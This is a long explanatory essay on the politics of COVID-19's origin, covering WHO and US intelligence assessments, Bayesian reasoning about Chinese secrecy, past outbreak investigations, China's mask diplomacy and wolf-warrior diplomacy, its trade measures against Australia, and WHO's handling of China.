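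In July 2021 Tedros proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Zeng Yixin, a Chinese deputy health minister, rejected the plan as arrogant towards science, and Chinese officials urged WHO to look in other countries and to investigate an American army laboratory. In January 2025 the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning was still repeating the first study's rating of a laboratory origin as "extremely unlikely" and citing the visits to Wuhan's laboratories as proof, according to Al Jazeera's *CIA says 'more likely' COVID-19 originated from a lab*.

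Tedros had meanwhile set up a standing advisory group of 27 experts. After 52 meetings, it concluded on 27 June 2025 that "the weight of available evidence" suggested the virus had spread to humans either directly from bats or through another animal. It also found that China had not shared much of the information needed to evaluate every hypothesis, and Tedros said that all of them had to remain under consideration. The group drew on some intelligence reports, but several American assessments were still secret.

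The group's conclusion rests only on the available evidence. Scientists have been able to study swabs, maps and sequences from the market, but not the laboratories' internal records. Evidence for spillover would therefore be easier to find even if both explanations were equally likely. This is a reason to treat the group's conclusion as provisional, but the missing records are not evidence of a laboratory accident.

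### The split among American intelligence agencies

American intelligence agencies have sources that scientists lack, but they also disagree about the virus's origin. The *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, issued in 2021 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, records broad agreement that China did not develop the virus as a weapon and that Chinese officials did not know of it before the outbreak. Every agency thought that both natural exposure to an infected animal and a laboratory incident were plausible explanations.

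The CIA changed its position in January 2025, assessing "with low confidence" that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. It added that both remained plausible, in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2025). Low confidence means that the evidence is deficient, inconclusive or contradictory. The agency's new director, John Ratcliffe, had long argued for a laboratory leak and published the finding two days after taking office. But his predecessor and the Biden administration had ordered the review, and the change did not rest on new intelligence, according to CP24's *CIA believes COVID-19 likely originated from a lab* (2025).

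A memo of 17 January 2025 gives each agency's position. It came out in June 2026 after a lawsuit by U.S. Right to Know, a campaigning newsroom, which described it in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. The National Intelligence Council, listed in the table, is the group of senior analysts who write joint assessments.

| Body | Origin it thinks more likely | Last confidence level made public |
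|---|---|---|
| CIA | Research-related incident | Low (2025) |
| FBI | Research-related incident | Moderate (2021) |
| Department of Energy | Research-related incident | Low (2023) |
| Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Spillover | Low (2021) |

The older confidence levels in the table may be out of date. By January 2025 two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgments because of new reporting, but censors blacked out the agencies' names and their reasons. The agencies read many of the same reports, so three agencies on one side do not amount to three independent pieces of evidence.

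In April 2025, the White House replaced the government's website on COVID tests and vaccines with a page that presented a laboratory leak as the virus's true origin. The page argued that the virus had a feature not found in nature, although furin cleavage sites have evolved naturally in other coronaviruses. It also argued that proof of a natural origin would have surfaced by then. This argument is weak because outsiders were not free to test farms and traders in 2020.

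Ten days later the Chinese government published a white paper on the pandemic. It cited the joint study as evidence against the laboratory hypothesis, claimed that the virus might have appeared in the United States before the outbreak in China, and called for the next stage of the search to take place there. Zhao Lijian had suggested a less polished version of this on Twitter in 2020, but the earliest known cluster of cases is still the one in Wuhan.

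On 18 June 2026 the departing Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released nearly 400 more pages, which ODNI's *Document Index* (2026) lists as 67 documents. The most important new one was a May 2020 report by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory. Its analysts found that the Wuhan institute had everything needed for an accidental release of a modified coronavirus. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* says they put "equal weight" on the escape of a modified virus, the escape of a natural one, and natural emergence.

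Taken literally, those weights make a research-related incident twice as likely as spillover. But the result depends on how the analysts divided up the possibilities. If they had also split natural emergence into infection directly from bats and infection through another animal, equal weights would have given each origin 50%. The conditions for an accident can also exist for years without one happening.

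In her press release, Gabbard went further than the documents and accused Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US institute for infectious diseases, of manipulating the intelligence assessments. The emails mostly show analysts discussing him, hearing his views and arguing with one another. James Erdman, a CIA officer who had reviewed the records, made a more serious charge in May 2026. He told a Senate committee that managers had altered or overridden the conclusions of analysts who favoured a laboratory origin, though he had found no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up. The CIA called this "dishonest political theater".

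Erdman's testimony also undermined a claim, popular with the agency's critics, that it had bribed analysts to change their minds. In *Nobody Needed a Bribe*, Hart (2026) admits that his conservative blog was wrong to repeat it. The argument over what remains secret continued in November 2026, when a retired CIA officer disputed ODNI's claim that it could release no more, as Kamb (2026) reported in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*.

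### A formal question to Beijing

Officials in Washington drafted a formal request to China for answers. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. Under Article V, members promise to consult one another about any problem that arises. In October and November 2026 the State Department released emails about the draft, and Hart's blog, Rational Ground, quotes them at length.

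On 29 December 2020, an office in the department's arms control bureau sent other agencies a draft cable asking China for consultations on activities related to the outbreak. The office gave them until the end of the next day to comment. The bureau's own biological weapons specialists did not know the draft was going out. The department has withheld the text.

The emails show a draft cable waiting for approval. It had probably not been sent to Beijing by 6 January 2021, when an official complained of the department's "failure to engage in proper demarches" (formal approaches to another government) and of being blocked by superiors. It is still unclear whether anyone sent the cable in the last two weeks of Trump's term.

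Christopher Ford, the senior official in charge of the bureau, has denied trying to stop the inquiry. In his open letter of June 2021, *The 'Lab-leak' inquiry at the State Department*, Ford writes that he wanted outside experts to test the bureau's claims before the government accused China of violating the Convention. His caution was reasonable, because the Convention covers weapons, and an accident in civilian research would not breach it. A request under Article V risked turning a question about laboratory safety into an accusation of illegal weapons work. But Ford's worry applied mainly to public accusations, and a carefully worded private question would have carried little risk.

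China might well have ignored it. Its officials had already failed to appear at a video meeting about the Convention, citing technical problems, according to The Washington Times (2021). It was the first time in four years they had refused such a meeting.

Instead, the department publicly accused China in a fact sheet published on 15 January 2021. It alleged that researchers at the Wuhan institute had fallen ill in autumn 2019 and criticised Beijing's "secrecy and non-disclosure", as quoted by The Post Millennial. The 2023 intelligence report concluded that the illnesses supported neither explanation, since many common diseases could have caused them.

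Washington handled a similar suspicion differently in October 2026, after the death of a worker from a plague research institute in Siberia. It formally requested information from Russia, citing the International Health Regulations, and Trump offered help. ABC News' *US issues formal complaint to Russia over response to suspected death* reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it irresponsible to speculate about an accidental release. Russian officials said they had found no accident and that tests showed no link between her death and her work.

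### What silence can prove

Many Americans take China's refusal to open its records as a sign of guilt. How far it should move anyone depends on how often an innocent government would refuse too. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a belief, gives the answer:

new odds = old odds × P(silence after an incident) ÷ P(silence after spillover)

Suppose someone considers a research-related incident and spillover equally likely, and thinks the Chinese government would withhold its records with probability 0.95 after an incident and 0.80 after spillover. If the government withholds them, her odds in favor of an incident become 1 × 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19 to 1, which raises her probability from 50% to 54%. Under the same assumptions, someone who started at 80% would go to 83%, and someone who started at 20% would go to 23%, so they would still disagree almost as much as before.

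The result depends heavily on how likely an innocent government would be to withhold its records. If that probability were only 20%, withholding them would raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 83%. People who find China's refusal damning are in effect assuming that an innocent government would be unlikely to refuse.

The higher number seems more realistic for China. In 2003 its officials hid the scale of the SARS epidemic, which came from animals. Spillover at the market would also embarrass them, since it would mean they had failed to control the wildlife trade after SARS. And they restricted information about the new virus before Washington had accused them of anything. When an American health official asked Shi Zhengli, the Wuhan institute's leading coronavirus researcher, for details early in 2020, Shi told her to "wait for official announcement", according to The Daily Signal's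 *Emails Reveal What US Officials Knew—and Feared—About Wuhan Lab* (2026).

Repeated refusals can also mislead if each is counted as separate evidence. Ten refusals that all follow from one decision in Beijing to share nothing provide little more evidence than one, but counting them separately would raise the probability of a given origin from 50% to 85%.

China was already secretive when the accusations began, and they gave it a reason to remain so. Even if its laboratories had nothing to do with the pandemic, their records might reveal safety lapses that American politicians could quote and states like Missouri could use in court. Clean records would not help much either, because people convinced of a leak would suspect that someone had edited them. An innocent government therefore has much to lose from disclosure and little to gain. The American side then treats the refusal to disclose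 as further proof and accuses China more loudly, which makes disclosure even riskier. As the probability that an innocent government stays silent rises from 0.80 towards 0.95, silence stops being useful evidence of guilt, even though the accuser finds it more convincing.

Americans have felt the same fear. Ralph Baric, a virologist at the University of North Carolina who had worked with the Wuhan institute, worried in his emails that a public statement on the origin and his own laboratory's work could serve "nefarious purposes" (Kamb, 2026, *Ralph Baric warned COVID statement could be used for 'nefarious purposes'*). The US government also withholds records. ODNI (2026) named seven other agencies and departments that had blacked out parts of its intelligence memos on the origin. They may have good reasons, such as protecting sources, so withholding information does not necessarily mean that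 a government is guilty.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk and cholera in Haiti

Investigators have settled disputes like this before. Beginning in April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people within weeks in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory there. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police took hospital records. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the American government, found the meat explanation plausible for years.

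In May 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief at the time, admitted that the military was responsible for the leak. Meselson's team was then able to visit the city. Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples and notes, which showed that the victims had breathed the bacteria in. The team also asked families where the victims had spent their days. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site on 2 April 1979, and farm animals had died in villages further along the same line. The team published these findings in 1994, 15 years after the leak.

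The answer came much sooner in Haiti, where cholera broke out in October 2010 for the first time in at least a century. People suspected a camp of UN peacekeepers from Nepal, where cholera was circulating, because sewage from the camp could reach a river used for drinking water. The UN denied that its troops were to blame, but within a year geneticists had compared bacteria from Haitian patients with samples from Nepal and found them almost identical.

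The UN took until 2016 to accept responsibility. It refused to compensate victims and claimed immunity when they sued in New York. An appeals court upheld that immunity in August 2016, and in December the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, apologised to Haitians for the UN's role. By then nearly 10,000 people had died. The timing suggests that the UN found it easier to apologise once an apology could no longer make it lose a lawsuit.

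In both cases, investigators obtained physical evidence that the accused had failed to destroy or did not control. Outsiders have no such evidence for COVID-19, neither a virus from a Wuhan freezer nor one from an infected market animal. The early patients are also a poorer guide to the source. Anthrax does not normally spread between people, so each case in Sverdlovsk could be traced to the source, but SARS-CoV-2 had probably passed through many people before doctors noticed it. A hidden notebook or a forgotten sample from a wildlife farm could still turn up, as the pathologists' samples did. But if nobody tested the right animals in late 2019, the Chinese government might be unable to prove that spillover happened even if it opened every file.

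## China's medical aid, combative diplomacy and trade measures against Australia

Chinese officials kept their records closed but wanted foreigners to think well of how China had handled the pandemic. In 2020 they donated medical supplies, publicly attacked critics, and restricted imports of Australian goods after Australia called for an independent inquiry. The donations won some goodwill, but the attacks mostly made foreigners less sympathetic to China. The trade measures did not change Australian policy, though they may have made other governments more careful.

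### Gifts and sales

In February 2020 China was short of protective equipment and accepted donations from abroad. Beijing asked the EU and other donors to be discreet about them, according to VoxEU's *China's mask diplomacy*. In March, when Chinese factories had recovered and China began sending supplies abroad, its officials publicized the shipments much more openly. Journalists called this "mask diplomacy", meaning giving or selling medical supplies abroad with publicity intended to win goodwill. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Mask Diplomacy* found that the Chinese tweets it examined mentioned aid from China far more often than aid to China.

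China sold far more medical supplies than it gave away, including about 500 masks for every one it donated. In a statement quoted in Business Insider India's *China touts assistance to fighting coronavirus*, the foreign ministry said in early May that the government had donated 53 million masks, 2.6 million gowns and 729 ventilators. It said Chinese firms had sold 26.6 billion masks, 130 million gowns and 48,000 ventilators over March and April.

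The ministry's figures leave out gifts from Chinese companies, cities and foundations. *Mask Wars* (Fuchs, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) used customs records that include these gifts and found that donations of all kinds made up about 1% of the value of China's medical exports in March and April. Ethiopia received the most, followed by Italy, the United States, Hungary, South Korea and Luxembourg. The American share was worth about $12 million, according to Good Authority's *China sent masks, gloves and gowns to many U.S. states*.

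However, customs records seem to miss many gifts. Telias and Urdinez (2022), in *China's Foreign Aid Political Drivers*, valued China's donations to Latin America and the Caribbean from February to June 2020 at $128 million, while Chinese customs recorded only $6 million. If customs recorded gifts as sales at the same rate for all destinations, the true share of gifts would be about 20% instead of 1%, and the other 80% would still have been sales.

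Ministers sometimes confused donations with purchases. Argentina's foreign minister thanked China for donations, but the newspaper La Nación pointed out that most of the supplies on the flights were purchases. Chile's health minister announced a gift of 500 ventilators, but the Chinese ambassador said he knew of no such promise. Telias and Urdinez began with 671 reported donations and had to discard 134 of them.

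### Who received the gifts

In Latin America, China's central government gave 41% of the Chinese donations that Telias and Urdinez recorded, measured by value. Most of the rest came from companies such as the carmaker Chery, from Chinese provinces and cities, and from the foundation of Jack Ma, founder of the online retailer Alibaba. Carnegie Endowment (2021) argues that the aid was not a single campaign run from Beijing.

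Donors could still follow the government's preferences without taking orders. Telias and Urdinez compared 33 countries and found that those with a closer official partnership with China received more aid. Each step up a four-level partnership scale went with about 50% more aid, and diplomatic recognition of Taiwan went with about 70% less. These percentages are unconverted logarithmic coefficients, and the usual conversion would give roughly 60% more and 50% less. How closely a country's UN votes matched those of the United States made no clear difference. The central government gave less to democracies, and Cuba and Venezuela were among its main beneficiaries.

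The partnership result is weaker than it looks because the regressions do not control for population, and China's closest partners in the region include populous countries such as Brazil, Mexico and Argentina. Per person, Brazil received 11 cents and Mexico 3 cents, while the small island of Dominica, which had no such partnership, received almost $11. The Taiwan result is stronger. Haiti and Paraguay, which both recognised Taiwan, received about one cent per person from China, and the Jack Ma Foundation gave nothing to any country without diplomatic relations with Beijing.

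Personal and local ties also affected who received aid. Maryland sent 20,000 pieces of protective equipment to Anhui, its partner province, in February 2020, and Anhui sent back 140,000 masks in April. Fuchs and colleagues compared how much each Chinese province sent to each country, which accounts for differences in how badly countries needed supplies. For each extra partnership with a province, a country received almost one and a half times as much in donations from it. China also sent more to countries that had helped it in January and February. *Mask wars* (Fuchs, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the study, adds that such partnerships seem to have reduced the early price rises for buyers.

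Withholding aid did not change Paraguay's policy on Taiwan early in the pandemic. On 17 April 2020 its senate voted 25 to 16 against recognising Beijing, a step proposed partly to gain access to Chinese supplies. Opponents cited reports of defective Chinese goods and said Taiwan was already helping enough. Vaccines later gave China more leverage. *China's Covid-19 Diplomacy* concludes that supplying them helped Beijing to quiet criticism in Latin America and influence policy on Taiwan, at least for a time. Nicaragua switched recognition to Beijing in December 2021 and received Chinese vaccine doses within days, although its government, under American sanctions, had other reasons to seek a new patron.

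### Italy, Serbia and the "politics of generosity"

China's best opportunity in Europe came in Italy, which had asked for masks and received no answer from any EU member. In mid-March the Chinese government sent nine medical staff with 30 tonnes of equipment, and the Alibaba and Jack Ma foundations sent 500,000 masks, according to Clingendael (2020). The aid was small compared with Italy's needs, but it arrived before most European aid. In a poll that spring by the Italian firm SWG, 52% of respondents named China as a friendly country and 17% named the United States.

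That warmth did not last, and by the summer 62% of Italians had an unfavourable opinion of China, up from 57% a year earlier, according to Pew. The two polls asked different questions, and someone can call a country friendly in an emergency and still dislike its government. But the aid had not made Italians fonder of China than they were before the pandemic. Italy joined the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of foreign infrastructure investment, in 2019 and left in December 2023.

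President Aleksandar Vučić was Serbia's most enthusiastic promoter of Chinese aid. On 15 March 2020, the day the EU's export permit rule took effect, he declared a state of emergency and called European solidarity "a fairy tale on paper". He said only China could help, as Queen Mary University of London's *Serbia and China steel friendship in the EU's backyard* recounts. Six days later he kissed the Chinese flag when a team of Chinese doctors landed in Belgrade.

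Vučić's anger had some basis, because Serbia was a candidate for EU membership and the permit rule treated it as an outsider. But he described the permit requirement as a ban. In the same address he said that Serbia had bought five million masks from China, so China's help was partly a sale (President of Serbia, *President Vučić declares the state of emergency*, 2020). The EU later gave Serbia money and paid for cargo flights that carried supplies from China. CEP, a Serbian research institute, argues that the government used Chinese aid to discredit the EU and justify a foreign policy of dealing with several powers at once. If that is right, Vučić used the publicity around Chinese aid for his own purposes at least as much as China did.

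Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, responded on 24 March by warning of "a struggle for influence through spinning and the 'politics of generosity'" in an article quoted by EU Neighbours South's *The Coronavirus pandemic and the new world it is creating*. He objected to the publicity but wanted countries to help each other. The complaint was awkward because the EU had contributed to the success of China's publicity. EU governments had sent China supplies in February with little publicity and then had none to offer Italy.

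Complaints about quality soon damaged China's image as a rescuer. At the end of March the Dutch health ministry recalled about 600,000 masks from a shipment of 1.3 million because they did not protect properly. Spain sent back 58,000 test kits made by the Chinese firm Shenzhen Bioeasy. The kits detected only 30% of infections, according to Euronews' *Netherlands recalls hundreds of thousands of defective Chinese face masks* (2020). The Chinese embassy in Madrid replied that Bioeasy had no Chinese licence to sell the kits.

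*Faults in China-supplied coronavirus equipment reported in Europe* (The Irish Times) shows that both governments had bought these goods. Hua Chunying, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, nevertheless compared them with gifts. She said that some of the aid China had received was defective too, but that "we chose to believe and respect the kind intentions" of the donors (quoted in Fortune, 2020). Buyers who have paid for tests, however, are entitled to ones that work, whatever the seller's intentions. Chinese officials had also taken credit for all the masks leaving China, so they found it hard to disown the bad ones. From 1 April Beijing required exporters of tests, masks and ventilators to prove that their products met Chinese standards, which also delayed some good shipments.

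### Embassies on the attack

"Wolf-warrior diplomacy" is the combative public style of some Chinese diplomats, named after a series of Chinese action films. *Chinese "Wolf Warrior" Diplomacy and Foreign Public Opinion* (Pan, 2024) contrasts it with the reserved manner of earlier Chinese diplomacy. Zhao Lijian's tweet about the American army was the most famous example in 2020, but Chinese embassies in other countries also insulted their hosts.

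On 12 April the Chinese embassy in Paris published an essay by an unnamed diplomat who claimed that French care-home workers had abandoned their posts overnight and left residents to die of hunger and disease. Two days later the French foreign minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, summoned the ambassador, Lu Shaye. In Brazil, Eduardo Bolsonaro, a congressman and the president's son, blamed China for hiding information about the virus, and the Chinese embassy tweeted that he had caught "a mental virus" on a trip to Miami. The Brazilian foreign ministry later told its staff not to give priority or publicity to Chinese donations, and 11 tonnes of equipment from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, got stuck on the way. Folha de São Paulo, which reported the order, also blamed logistics for the delay. The tweet may have made little difference, because the Brazilian president was already hostile to China.

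Chinese officials also used private pressure. In April a draft report by the EU's diplomatic service on false information about the pandemic accused China of running a global disinformation campaign to deflect blame and improve its image. After details leaked, Chinese officials warned European diplomats that publishing the report would harm relations. The version published on 24 April dropped that accusation but still mentioned false claims from Chinese state-backed sources. The New York Times obtained internal emails in which an EU analyst complained that the service was appeasing Beijing. Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, told the European Parliament that nobody had bowed to pressure and that the draft was a separate internal document.

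The emails strongly suggest that Chinese objections had some effect. But China gained only a few weeks of gentler wording, and the resulting news coverage made the original accusation better known than the report would have. In June the European Commission and Borrell publicly named both Russia and China as sources of disinformation about the pandemic.

Opinion of China worsened in most of the rich countries that Pew surveyed in both 2019 and the summer of 2020. Unfavourable views rose from 70% to 85% in Sweden, from 58% to 73% in the Netherlands and from 56% to 71% in Germany. Aggressive diplomacy may have contributed, but the surveys cannot separate its effect from that of other news. People were also judging how China had handled the outbreak, and China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong while the 2020 survey was under way.

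### An experiment with real tweets

A survey experiment in India came closer to isolating the effect. In May 2020 the researchers recruited 2,319 people online and randomly divided them into three groups. One group read five friendly tweets by China's ambassador and foreign ministry, including some about donations to the Indian Red Cross and WHO. Another read five tweets by the ministry and Zhao Lijian that attacked the United States as a threat to world peace. The third read tweets about entertainment. Everyone then answered questions about China's government, its people, its response to the pandemic and India's policy towards it.

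On 15 June Chinese and Indian soldiers fought on their disputed border, and at least 20 Indians died. Within days the researchers repeated the experiment with 2,358 more people, which let them test the same tweets on an angry public.

The friendly tweets improved opinion on all four subjects, in most cases by about a tenth of a standard deviation. That would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 54th, a small gain from five tweets. The effect was about as large after the border clash as before it. The tweets attacking the United States had no measurable effect in May. After the clash they backfired, making Indians think worse of the Chinese people and better of Americans.

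The respondents were mostly under 40, answered in English and gave their opinions right after reading, so the effects may be smaller or shorter-lived among the wider public. The comparison with the clash was exploratory and not planned in advance. The hostile tweets also criticised a distant country. A French nurse reading that her colleagues had let patients starve would probably react more strongly than an Indian student reading about American foreign policy.

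Still, the results suggest that Chinese diplomats did better abroad when they talked about aid. Only about 5% of their tweets were combative, according to one estimate, but foreign news organisations gave those far more attention. *How 'mask diplomacy' helps cultivate a positive image of China abroad*, by Brazys, Dukalskis and Müller, also finds that publicity about aid had some effect on China's image.

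Some diplomats may have kept insulting people because they were writing for readers at home, including their superiors. Annoying the French might make a diplomat famous, and sounding weak could draw nationalist criticism on Chinese social media. In June 2021 state media reported that Xi had told party leaders to present a "trustworthy, lovable and respectable" image of China, and in January 2023 the foreign ministry moved Zhao to a less visible job. But combative diplomats could still do well. In 2025 Beijing made Lu Shaye, the former ambassador in Paris, its special representative for European affairs.

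### Australia calls for an inquiry

On 19 April 2020, Marise Payne, Australia's foreign minister, called for an independent international review of the pandemic's origin and early handling. She did not think the WHO should run it. Prime Minister Scott Morrison lobbied other leaders for support and suggested giving international health investigators powers like those of weapons inspectors. Australia had not agreed the plan with its partners beforehand, and Beijing took it as an accusation made on Washington's behalf.

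A week later the Chinese ambassador in Canberra, Cheng Jingye, told the Australian Financial Review that Chinese consumers might ask why they should drink Australian wine or eat Australian beef. Payne warned against "economic coercion". In May, China stopped buying from four Australian beef plants and put heavy duties on Australian barley.

The barley duties took effect on 19 May, the same day the World Health Assembly adopted an EU-drafted resolution calling for an "impartial, independent and comprehensive evaluation" of the international response to the pandemic. More than 130 countries sponsored the resolution, and both Australia and China supported it. It did not name China or Wuhan, and it let WHO's Director-General decide when the evaluation should begin. It also asked WHO to look for the animal source of the virus. The resolution was much weaker than Morrison's proposal for inspectors.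 Australian ministers welcomed the vote as support for their position, but the Chinese embassy said it was "a joke" to claim that the resolution vindicated Australia's proposal.

China went on to restrict more Australian goods over the following months. It also disrupted imports of timber, cotton, copper ore and hay.

| Product | What China did | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | Suspended individual meat plants, beginning with four | 12 May 2020 | December 2024 |
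| Barley | Duties totalling 80.5% | 19 May 2020 | August 2023 |
| Coal | Unannounced ban on imports | October 2020 | Early 2023 |
| Lobster | Customs delays, then an effective ban | About November 2020 | December 2024 |
| Wine | Provisional duties of 107.1% to 212.1%, then final duties of 116.2% to 218.4% | November 2020 | March 2024 |

The Chinese government never called these measures sanctions. It said the barley and wine duties were a response to dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices), and it cited labelling errors, pests or contamination as reasons for other measures. It never announced the coal ban. These explanations gave China some protection at the WTO and a way to back down without admitting anything. They also left loopholes. Beef exporters, for example, sent cattle to Australian plants that still had their Chinese licences.

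### Punishment for the inquiry, or for older disputes?

Cheng's interview is the best evidence that China was punishing Australia for calling for an inquiry. He brought up wine and beef while discussing the inquiry, and China restricted some Australian beef imports within about two weeks.

This explanation fits the barley duties less well. China had opened its anti-dumping case in November 2018, and WTO rules limit such cases to 18 months, so a decision was due by 19 May 2020 regardless of Payne's call for an inquiry in April. Australia had itself imposed anti-dumping duties on Chinese steel and aluminium for years. The call for an inquiry may still have made the barley duties higher or a compromise less likely.

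Relations had been getting worse for years. In 2018 Australia passed laws against foreign interference, which Beijing saw as aimed at China, and barred the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G mobile network. In November 2020 the Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances. The list included the call for an inquiry, the Huawei ban, the interference laws, blocked Chinese investments, criticism over Xinjiang and Hong Kong, and hostile news coverage. A Chinese official told the journalists that if Australia made China the enemy, China would be the enemy.

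The Assembly had adopted its resolution, with Beijing's support, before China restricted Australian coal, lobster and wine. Further pressure could not undo the inquiry, but it might still discourage Australia from criticising China over other matters, or warn other countries. Domestic interests may also have contributed, since Chinese coal mines and winemakers gained from weaker foreign competition. Most likely, the call for an inquiry turned a long dispute into a trade campaign and influenced its timing, while older grievances made the campaign grow and last for years.

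### What the measures cost Australia

For two decades, Australian leaders had hoped that "hot economics" would survive "cold politics" with China, as Ferguson and Lim put it in *Economic Power and Vulnerability in Sino-Australian Relations*. Some of the targeted industries had come to rely heavily on Chinese buyers. China bought 96% of Australia's exported lobsters and more than half of its barley, cotton and timber logs.

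How much an exporter loses depends on what it can sell elsewhere and at what price. If it can resell a share *s* of its goods at a discount *d*, then

share of revenue lost = 1 − *s* × (1 − *d*)

In a hypothetical example, a mining company that finds new buyers for 90% of its coal at a 10% discount loses 19% of the revenue it used to earn in China. A winemaker that can sell only 30% of its wine elsewhere, at a 20% discount, loses 76%.

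Australian coal and copper exporters were in a stronger position because their products are much the same wherever they come from. When Chinese smelters bought more copper ore from Chile, Chile had less for its other customers, and Australian mines supplied Japan, South Korea and Europe instead. Coal went to India, Japan and South Korea, and barley to Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Mexico. Lobster fishers had few other large markets, but smugglers took much of their catch from Hong Kong into mainland China by truck and speedboat. Wine producers suffered more because it takes years to build a brand in a new country.

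China also did not restrict its largest import from Australia, iron ore, which its steel mills needed. It bought $43.9 billion worth in 2019, almost eight times the combined value of the seven farm, fishery and forestry products it targeted. Australia's total goods exports to China fell by only 2% in 2020.

That small fall hides real losses. Engineering News' *Chinese tensions costing Australia billions* reports an early study's estimate that Australia lost $4.9 billion in revenue in the Chinese market between July 2020 and February 2021. Wickes (2024), in *Chinese trade sanctions against Australia*, estimates that losses in that market grew from A$3 billion in 2020 to A$31 billion in 2022. These estimates assume that Australia would otherwise have kept its share of Chinese imports, and they do not subtract extra sales to other countries. The Institute for International Trade's *Quantifying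 the impact of Chinese coercion on key Australian commodity exports* (2023) subtracts these sales and estimates losses of about A$11 billion for 2022 and A$20 billion for the three years together, mostly from coal.

The A$31 billion figure for 2022 uses that year's prices, when coal was extremely expensive, while the A$11 billion figure uses 2019 prices, so the gap between them does not mean that Australia recovered two-thirds of its losses elsewhere. Even so, A$20 billion over three years is less than 2% of Australia's goods export earnings at their pre-dispute level. The institute attributes much of this to luck, because commodity prices happened to be high. If China had acted during a slump, other buyers would have paid less and the Australian government would have faced angrier exporters.

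Australia did not give way on any of Beijing's main complaints. By 2022 there was a broad consensus that the campaign had failed, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Exploring the Domestic Foundations of Chinese Economic Sanctions*. In September 2021 Australia agreed to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help, a plan aimed largely at countering China. The share of Australians with an unfavourable view of China rose from 57% in 2019 to 81% in the summer of 2020, the largest increase in any country Pew surveyed. This rise came before the measures on wine and coal.

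China began to lift its restrictions after Anthony Albanese became prime minister in May 2022. He avoided public quarrels with Beijing but kept the ban on Huawei, the foreign interference laws and the submarine plan. In April 2023 Australia suspended its WTO complaint about barley while China reviewed the duties, and China removed them that August. The two governments used the same approach for wine. China got a more polite Australian government and avoided a possible defeat at the WTO, but it gained little else from three years of trade restrictions.

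### Were other governments deterred?

The campaign might still have been worthwhile for Beijing if it deterred other countries from calling for an inquiry. This is hard to check, because governments rarely announce that they have decided not to call for one.

European leaders called for an investigation despite the early threats. Days after Cheng's interview, Sweden's health minister said her government would ask the EU to press for one, and Ursula von der Leyen said she wanted China to help establish how the virus had emerged. In March 2021, Australia, by then under the full set of restrictions, joined 13 other governments in a statement criticising the delays and lack of data in WHO's study of the virus's origin. The signatories included South Korea, Japan and Norway, which had all faced Chinese economic pressure before. In June the G7 called for a further study, including work in China.

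However, most of these governments made their requests jointly and through WHO. Australia's experience may have led them to do so, because China would find it much harder to punish 14 trading partners at once. But they might have done so anyway, since a joint request was more likely to succeed. New Zealand, which sold more to China than to any other country, did not sign the March statement and said it wanted to study the report first. Two months earlier, its trade minister had advised Australia to show China more respect. This looks like caution about trade, although New Zealand had usually been milder than Australia in criticising China even before 2020.

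Beijing has continued to use the same method. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. China told its citizens to avoid travelling to Japan and stopped imports of Japanese seafood. Chinese leaders apparently still think such measures are worthwhile, perhaps because they expect other governments to take note or want to look firm at home.

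## The World Health Organization: American withdrawal and Taiwan's exclusion

WHO depended on China for access and case data, which gave Beijing influence over the agency. Using this influence hurt China less than punishing Australia, which it could do only by refusing goods that Chinese buyers wanted. The Trump administration said WHO had deferred to Beijing in January 2020, and gave this as a reason when it moved to leave the agency in 2020 and again in 2025. Critics also point to Taiwan, which has not attended the World Health Assembly since 2016 because Beijing objects.

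### Praise in public, complaints in private

Tedros, WHO's Director-General, met Xi Jinping in Beijing on 28 January 2020 and afterwards praised Chinese leaders for their "transparency". Two days later, when he declared an international emergency, he said China was "setting a new standard for outbreak response". By then officials in Wuhan and Beijing had kept early warnings from the public.

Tedros's staff were less impressed with China's cooperation. In June 2020 the Associated Press published extracts from recordings of WHO's internal meetings that January. Maria Van Kerkhove, who led WHO's technical work on the virus, told colleagues they were working from "very minimal information". Gauden Galea, WHO's representative in China, complained that Chinese officials gave WHO news only 15 minutes before it appeared on state television. Michael Ryan, the head of emergencies, feared a repeat of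 SARS and wanted to press Beijing harder. The Associated Press also found that three Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before the authorities released it.

The recordings show that WHO's leaders knew China was holding back information and praised it anyway, so the public got a rosier picture than the staff had. In January 2026 WHO still claimed that it had "shared all information it had rapidly and transparently", in a statement that HIFA reposted as *WHO statement on notification of withdrawal of the United States* (2026). This claim is hard to accept, because governments deciding how far to trust Chinese case numbers would have wanted to know about Galea's complaint.

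WHO's defence is that it needed access to China and that public criticism would have ended the little it had. That access did have some benefit, since a joint mission of Chinese and foreign experts, including Americans, toured China from 16 to 24 February and gave other countries their first detailed account of how severe the disease was and how Chinese cities had contained it.

WHO had been blunter with China during the SARS outbreak of 2003. In April its head, Gro Harlem Brundtland, said publicly that China should have been more open about the disease in the early months. WHO also advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong and the neighbouring province of Guangdong. Later that month Beijing dismissed its health minister and began to report many more cases. Brundtland's criticism was only part of the pressure on Beijing, since a Chinese military doctor had also exposed the cover-up to foreign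 journalists. Still, the episode suggests that WHO could have criticised China more openly in 2020 than it did.

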